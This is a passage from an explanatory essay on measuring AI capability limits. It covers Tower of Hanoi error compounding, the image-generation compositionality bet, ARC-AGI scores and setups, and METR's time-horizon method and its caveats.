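Some critics had a simpler explanation for the collapse. A Tower of Hanoi solution counts only if every move is right, so a very small error rate is enough to ruin a long one. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting through all the moves is

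P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle in about 77% of attempts and the twelve-disk puzzle in 2%. On a graph of success against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed. Making errors ten times rarer would let the model handle only slightly more than three extra disks at the same success rate.

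Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose that a model which truly reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt fall points to shallow pattern matching. But by the formula above, which also appears in their paper, if a model applies the right method with rare slips, its accuracy will also drop abruptly.

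The Apple team replied that it had removed the randomness. A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the likeliest. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with this setting. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsing at nine. So random token choices are not the main cause of the collapse. But errors can still add up without randomness, because the likeliest token may itself be wrong.

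The arithmetic doesn't fit the data very well. A first error at around move 45 implies that the model gets about one move in 45 wrong. At that rate it would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. It also got past 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate can't produce this pattern, so something about a larger puzzle makes even the early moves less reliable.

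The formula also doesn't allow for a model noticing and correcting a mistake, as Lawsen points out. Even a perfect fit wouldn't settle the original question. Some people will say that a reasoner who understands the procedure should be able to follow it for as long as necessary, and others that anyone who writes out a thousand moves will make a mistake somewhere. Human scores on the same puzzles would help, but the Apple paper doesn't report any.

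### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly from the technology company Cognizant, got a language model through a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and requested one move at a time. For each request, the model received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next request.

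The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and, as a worst case, that all the wrong votes agree with each other. The right answer then wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9% and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle is 99.9%. With a lead of two, that chance drops to 35%, and with only one vote per move it is practically zero.

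Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. The team found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones, so it discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked the model again. Some moves were still difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. It seems to have risen in the Apple experiments, where the model wrote out everything in one go. Meyerson and colleagues think a long record of earlier moves makes a model less reliable, so a fresh start for every move helps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also got fresh starts in the Spanish experiment, and failed. The strategy may explain the difference. Players have long known that they can solve this puzzle by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg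 along and making the only legal move with another disk. Someone who follows this rule needs to know only the last move and the current position. Without such a rule, a model has to work out the plan again from the middle of the puzzle at each fresh start. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the model and the voting.

The million-move result shows that systems built from language models can handle more than eight disks. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided, because people designed the steps and ordinary software kept the process going.

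### The same question in newer models

Several groups have tested later models on similar tasks. Utsho and colleagues gave nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that accuracy still drops abruptly beyond some puzzle size, often by more than 50%. The paper deserves some caution, since its worked solution to a water-jug puzzle stops one step before reaching the required amount. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on Blocks World, and that its thinking grows in proportion to the length of the plan. It did not show the shrinking effort seen in 2025.

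The most informative test uses a task that no model could have memorised. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generate a random logical formula with many terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to identify the next term. To do this, it must first calculate what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that out. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in each row, this can take roughly 2,000 small checks.

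With 15 known terms, two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, got 10 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 respectively. With 127 terms, each got 3 out of 100, where guessing would succeed once in 220 tries. When the researchers let them write and run code, Sol got 50 out of 50 and Opus got 49. At 255 terms, both still scored above 95% with code on the requests that went through, compared with 1% or less without it.

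A follow-up with two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba separates writing a program from running it. The researchers let each model solve one step with code, then asked for the next step without letting it run code. Accuracy stayed below 1%, even though the working program was still in the conversation and the model could revise its answer three times. So the models had a correct method but could not carry it out by hand. The Apple paper found much the same failure, and in models more than a year newer it still disappears as soon as they can run code.

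Anyone who concluded in 2025 that AI systems would be unable to handle long procedures was proved wrong within months. But the narrower prediction that language models without tools would keep losing track of long exact calculations has held up so far.

### Arithmetic with irrelevant details

Several of the Apple researchers had earlier examined language models' nearly full marks on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, turned 100 of these problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and were usually a little lower than on the originals, which is what would happen if the models had trained on the original problems.

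They then added a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, the accuracy of the weakest models fell by more than 65 percentage points. That of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from about 95% to 77%.

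To test whether the models just needed to be shown what to do, the team put eight worked examples in the prompt, in some cases solutions to the same problem without the extra detail. This hardly helped most of the models they tried it on, so poor instructions are an unlikely explanation.

The results are weaker evidence that models can't reason, though many people read them that way. A model that still gets 77% right is ignoring the irrelevant detail most of the time, so it has the ability but applies it unreliably. The study also has no human scores for the altered problems, and some pupils would surely subtract the kiwis too, because they expect every number in an exam question to matter. The best model tested also lost far less accuracy than the weakest ones, which suggests a weakness that shrinks as models improve more than a permanent limit.

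### Giving models the same preparation as people

Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* retested models on nested grammar after giving them some of the preparation that only the human subjects had received before. The test uses sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the other nouns in between.

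Lampinen's prompt contained much less material than the training people received, yet with it large models handled even deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. He then reexamined the original human data and found that people may have done no better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. If so, the earlier study had compared practised people with unpractised models, and the apparent gap between them was an artefact of the test.

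Researchers tried adding examples to the prompt for both the kiwi problems and the nested sentences. The failure on the kiwi problems mostly remained, but the failure on the nested sentences disappeared, so it had never been good evidence of a missing ability.

### Old failures and selected questions

Even a careful experiment's results apply only to the models it tested, and readers often forget this. Bowman gives the example of a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who also added irrelevant text, in this case distracting sentences in passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39 on one version of the altered test and 50 on another. By 2019 a model called XLNet scored 69 and 77 on the same two versions, making about half as many errors. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems",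 and other papers did the same.

Papers often analyse models that have already been superseded, because analysing a model takes longer than releasing the next one. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. The typical gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Readers of this literature see the successes of new models next to the failures of old ones, and may conclude that the successes are fake.

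The Apple paper came out quickly by this standard, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only a few months old. But someone who cites it now, in late 2026, as evidence of what "today's models" can't do is repeating the mistake Bowman describes.

He also objects to adversarial test sets, which consist of questions people wrote or selected because some model got them wrong. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a patient question-writer can still collect a thousand of its mistakes, and the model will score zero on a test made of them. Similar models will also do badly. These scores don't measure how good the models are, because selecting questions this way would produce a low score for any imperfect model.

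The same trick would work on people. In many language tasks, some answers are matters of judgement, so even a careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority. That annotator would score 0% on a test made up of only those cases. Bowman still found papers that treated low scores on adversarial sets as measurements of ability. One concluded that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

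Bowman leaves open whether such tests are a fair way to compare models, which he treats as a separate question. The tests can also help developers find weaknesses to work on.

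## Visual tests repeated over several years

The simplest way to find out whether a weakness lasts is to repeat the same test on newer models. People have done this since 2022 with image generators, which are programs that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The early ones drew well but were bad at compositionality, which means correctly building a whole from specified parts and relations. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, the lipstick often ended up on the astronaut.

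### A bet about stained glass

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. One was to show a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The results included a half-human, half-raven creature and a library with a stained-glass window in it. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to go away "with a few months of future research".

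A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. In Vitor's view, such scenes required an internal model of the world, which DALL-E 2 and the language models of the time lacked. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that a real solution would take something close to human-level AI.

Alexander offered to bet $100 on the raven picture alone. Vitor wanted several prompts that combined things in different ways, and they settled on five:

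- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space with a fox in lipstick in his arms
- in pixel art, a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disputes.

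This rule is strict about accuracy but lenient about reliability. If each image has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 40% when p is 5% and 89% when p is 20%, so a model could win the bet while getting most of its images wrong.

### Three years of scoring

DALL-E 2 got none of the five in June 2022. Alexander refused it the farmer because he was standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. Later models did better:

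| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, late 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | no | no (0 of 10 images) | no | yes |
| Cat in top hat | yes | yes (9 of 10) | yes | yes |
| Llama with bell | no (raters split) | no (0 of 10) | yes | yes |
| Fox in lipstick | no | no (0 of 10) | disputed | yes |
| Farmer with basketball | no | yes (2 of 10) | yes | yes |
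| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |

The September 2022 score is lower than the one Alexander first announced. Google had run the prompts for him on Imagen, an unreleased model, with robots in place of people because Imagen did not draw humans. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct and declared victory in an Astral Codex Ten post, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Many readers disagreed, so Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat. Five accepted the best llama, partly because the others weren't sure the globe at its rear was a bell. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer.

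Surge AI also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. This is a good check because someone who knows what a picture should contain tends to see it there. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until 2025.

In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer models. None of Midjourney's 50 images was right. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer, and two of its fox pictures were near misses. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt took the lipstick for a tongue or a cherry. If the company had accepted either picture, the score would have been three and the bet would effectively have been over.

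Forecasters had expected Alexander to win by then. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which 85 people answered, stood at 90%. Alexander reports 62% from prediction markets. One miss doesn't discredit a 90% forecast, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. The forecasters also had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get, and the result depended on how strictly Chen judged two borderline foxes.

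The scoring in late 2024 was informal because Alexander couldn't reach Chen. Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, since its raven picture wasn't stained glass and its fox had no lipstick. A reader who tried the same model reported that it got everything except the raven. The two may have graded differently, or the model may have drawn a better fox for the reader, because it makes a new picture every time.

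Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that on 1 June 2025 GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The basketball's color was questionable, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor was wrong that these scenes would need something close to human-level AI, but Alexander had predicted "a few months" and it took three years. It is less clear whether the same kind of technology solved the problem. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, while in GPT-4o the language model that reads the prompt also generates the image. But Imagen 3, also a diffusion model, had already solved most of the problem.

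### Whether the model had learned to compose

Alexander said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Gary Marcus had argued for years that it would not without a new approach. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that this showed mastery. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could have made extra training examples for exactly these cases. Even if neither happened, success on some prompts doesn't imply success on others.

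Marcus backed this up with a new prompt describing five characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had only two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in under an hour, and predicted that anyone could still do the same in December 2027 "because of limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models).

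It is hard to say how much of GPT-4o's success came from contamination. Marcus's stage prompt is new, but it is also much harder than any of the five in the bet, with more figures and bodies with the wrong number of parts, so the model may have failed for either reason. Marcus also mentions that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that wasn't one of Alexander's prompts, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it.

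Making a prompt public doesn't guarantee that later models will get it right either. Marcus made the prompt "Horse rides astronaut" well known in 2022, because early models kept putting the astronaut on the horse. In June 2025 he tried it on Google's new Imagen 4 and got no correct picture in four attempts (*Image generation*). Hundreds of labelled bicycle diagrams are online, but *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* describes one from ChatGPT that labels a brake as part of the frame. So the bet's prompts having been public for three years can't be the whole reason that GPT-4o got them right.

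Alexander tried a harder prompt himself, describing a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven with a key in its mouth sat on its shoulder. GPT-4o didn't get it quite right. He compared the model to a person who hears a long description once and has to keep it all in mind. On this view, the problem will go away when models can plan a picture, draw part of it, check it against the prompt and carry on. He said he couldn't prove this, and noted that, unlike that person, the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

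Small errors also add up over a long prompt, as they do over the moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution. If a model gets each element of a scene right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all of a ten-element scene right about 60% of the time. A critic can therefore always find a failure by adding more animals. This makes Marcus's prediction fairly safe unless somebody sets a limit in advance on how complicated the prompts may be.

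### Old prompts and new ones

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus, has done something closer to a controlled comparison. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT the same 17 prompts in November 2024 and July 2025, allowing three attempts at each and describing the mistake after every wrong picture. ChatGPT failed on 11 prompts in November and four in July. By July it could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but it still couldn't put an eagle's wings on an aeroplane without leaving some of the plane's own wings on. It also failed on a bicycle without wheels, though Davis's last complaint was about the chain, and a more lenient grader might have accepted the picture.

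Davis's prompts were public too, at least the ones he first tried in 2022. When Google released the image model Nano Banana in 2025, Marcus changed the details of the rabbit prompt to avoid anything the model might have trained on. He counts the result among the model's "persistent failures with parts and wholes" in *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*.

By April 2026 people were combining the old tests in a single prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models by having them draw a pelican on a bicycle, posted a picture that another user had made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompt put a horse on an astronaut, the astronaut on a pelican and the pelican on a bicycle. The model drew all four in the right order and added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Less than a year earlier, Imagen 4 had failed with just the horse and the astronaut. The picture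 shows that the newer model can get such a scene right, but not how often it does, since people tend to share the pictures that work.

The same model failed a test that sounds easier. Will Keleher asks every new image generator to draw the silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* reports that this model came closest so far, because it left off a leg, though the wrong one. When Keleher tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs and part of a sixth. The horse and spider results suggest that by 2026 models had become quite good at arranging whole objects but were still poor at altering their parts, though two prompts are very little evidence.

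*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, used about 5,250 prompts and found that six leading image models still struggled with prompts that called for several objects, exact counts, particular spatial relations or properties matched to the right objects. Marcus's prediction has a year to run, and on this evidence it was still holding in early 2026.

### When the grader goes out of date

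Judging thousands of pictures by hand for every new model is impractical, so researchers use automatic graders. *GenEval* (2023) introduced a popular one, which uses an object-detection program to check whether a picture contains the things in the prompt, in the right number, colour and position. In a comparison with human judgements of 1,200 images, the grader's results matched the human judgements 91% of the time when the judges were unanimous.

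Three years later, *EPIC* (2026) applied the same grader to images from a new method, and it marked 227 of them as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged that 190 of those, or 84%, were in fact right. The grader's rules hadn't changed, but the images had, and its agreement with people in 2023 didn't carry over. The scores alone would have shown progress levelling off, partly because the grader was marking correct images as wrong. The audit has its own weaknesses, since another AI model did the judging and checked only the images that had failed. Some of the images that passed may have been wrong.

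GenEval 2 replaced the original in 2025. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), it has 800 prompts, 100 at each level of complexity from three elements to ten. Unlike a collection of favourite prompts, it can show how quickly accuracy falls as scenes get more complicated, which makes it a sensible design for the problem Alexander and Marcus argued over.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI series, begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a more systematic attempt to follow a single weakness. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few before-and-after pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation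 that runs the tests. Official scores come only from unpublished tasks, so a model can't have memorised the answers from the web.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced these puzzles with the unexplained games that GPT-6 Astra played so efficiently. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. The early and recent scores on the three versions are:

| Version | Early score | Best score by late 2026 |
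|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 100% |

Models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on the first version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. A straight-line projection from scores up to mid-2024 would have put such results decades away.

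But the ability was narrower than it looked. The o3 model that OpenAI eventually released scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. OpenAI had trained the early version on the public practice puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still give it a lot of practice at that type of puzzle.

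The second version stayed difficult for about a year and a half. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and several other models above 90%. Small systems improved just as fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest, where entries have to run offline on modest hardware, rose from 24% to 91.25%. One of the top entries, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), uses several copies of a freely available language model to write small programs for each puzzle, test them and revise the answers. Frieder attributes its results to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

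Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. It is hundreds of times smaller than a typical commercial model, and nobody would expect it to write software or answer a letter. Its score is still close to the one Claude Opus 4.5 got a year earlier on a different set of tasks. A middling score on ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't require general ability, though a near-perfect one might.

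The human figures also need careful reading. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% by the official measure on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

Each version starts with low AI scores by design, because the foundation looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A score near zero at launch is therefore weak evidence of how far AI is behind people in general. Later results are more informative. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people in unfamiliar games, even once it could finish them. But six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline.

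### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's standard setup and 100% in another. The model was the same, but the setups differed in how much it could remember.

OpenAI had noticed in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on what are basically small puzzle games, even though it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that these models reason privately before each action, and the test software deleted that reasoning after each one. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

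OpenAI changed two settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect on the unpublished games. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, got these scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

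| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model keeps its reasoning, effort makes almost no difference, so the games are well within its ability. In the standard setup, it does much better with more effort, presumably because it has to reconstruct so much at every step. But in that setup it also does better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately loses nothing when the software deletes private reasoning, but that is a guess.

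So GPT-6.2 Astra's missing 30 points come from elicitation and aren't evidence that it can't work out unfamiliar games. The human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so the setup that keeps the model's reasoning is the fairer comparison with people. The foundation still reports both scores because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to handle the standard setup by writing itself good notes, and because a common setup makes it easier to compare companies. The choice of setup changes which model comes first. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard setup, with 81.2%, but in the foundation's list of best scores it has 97.7% and is behind GPT-6.2.

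Without a rule, better test conditions could turn into coaching. Chollet's rule, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is that test software must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format. General settings that every customer can use are fair if the tester reports them and the cost. The article's headline shows how easily a comparison can mislead. It relies on OpenAI's 38.3% against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games. The official scores are for the unpublished games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had done markedly worse under the same standard setup.

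The setup can't explain all of the rise from 0.43% to 100%, because OpenAI's models went from below 1% to 70.3% within the year in the standard setup alone. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and said the key question was how robustly it can build models of unfamiliar worlds. The foundation doesn't claim that the result amounts to general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

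### What repeating a test can settle

When later models pass test items that earlier ones failed, under the same rule, the earlier failures did not reflect a lasting limit on those items. GPT-4o's picture settled this for the lipsticked fox, even if it took luck or special training. Repeating old items can't show whether the whole kind of task has become easy, because everyone has had years to prepare for them.

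To find out whether GPT-4o had memorised the bet's prompts, someone could write fifty new ones with the same structure, such as a baker in a submarine holding a goose that wears spectacles, and compare the success rates. The new prompts would have to be as hard as the old ones, which could be checked by running an older model on them. If GPT-4o did equally well on both sets, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation for its success. The examples that Marcus and Alexander traded were new but also harder, so they couldn't show whether the model had memorised the old prompts or improved. ARC-AGI uses unpublished puzzles to guard against memorisation. A change of format is a tougher test than new puzzles in a familiar format, though o3 scored only 3% even when the format stayed the same.

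The grading has to stay the same too, or a rising score may only reflect more lenient standards. It helps to write down beforehand what counts as a bell on a tail, how many attempts the model gets and what it may remember between them. Similarly, *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) has an independent judge write a separate list of requirements for every prompt. Automatic graders need regular checks against people, including on new pictures. Pramanik and colleagues checked 24,012 of their detector's findings by hand and found that about 97% were correct. For a test as small as the bet, which had five prompts and a threshold of three, it is also worth publishing how many of the ten images passed for each prompt. DALL-E 3 got two of its ten farmers right and nine of its ten cats, but both prompts counted equally towards its score.

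## How fast weak areas catch up

Repeating a test can show that a weakness has gone, but it gives little idea of how long the remaining ones will last. To estimate that, researchers need to measure how fast strong and weak areas are improving on the same scale. The most widely used scale is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

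### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. The people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI system attempts every task six times. How long the AI takes doesn't affect its time horizon, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than a person.

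METR then fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to each system's results. The chance of success is close to 100% for very short tasks, falls as tasks get longer and approaches zero for very long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the system's horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by β, so β measures how much length matters. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6. With that value, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 35% at four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

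A model's time horizon summarizes uneven abilities. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same consistency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would give if attempts were independent. So GPT-5 can probably either do a particular two-hour job or not, and its horizon doesn't show which.

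The human times are also for people who are new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

### How precise the horizons are

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, from November. Models' time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

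METR badly needed the new tasks. It had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR 2026), but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to pin down the task length at which its success rate falls, so the margins of error become very wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

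Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a test is nearly saturated, meaning top systems score too high for it to distinguish them. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

Another weakness is that METR has no valid human timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and uses expert estimates instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian. A researcher who helped develop the method, writing for METR, says most of the longer tasks rely on such estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

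*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, recalculated the results to see how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that affects every model equally changes the height of a trend line but not its slope. The slope would also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

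None of this addresses the complaint that the tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. The systems also score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons extrapolated from another index instead of METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any three-day office job.

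### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, at about one or two minutes, but grew at a similar rate.

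Tesla's driver-assistance system was improving much more slowly, and its horizon doubled only about every 20 months. METR calculated this from drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over, though drivers may use the system only where they trust it. METR also thinks that Waymo, a rival, was probably far ahead, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's product more than the difficulty of driving.

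METR found no area where progress had clearly slowed down, but its comparison used popular benchmarks, which probably leave out any kind of work in which AI is making no progress. People who design benchmarks usually pick tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

The data were also rough. METR ran almost no new experiments and had to estimate many of the human times. For one set of mathematics problems, METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, he used his own approximate times from preparing for job interviews. OSWorld, the main test of computer use, had only overall scores, so METR assumed β was 0.6, as it was for software. The gap between computer use and software is large enough that it would remain even if these estimates were far off, but the data are too rough to distinguish 40-fold from 100-fold.

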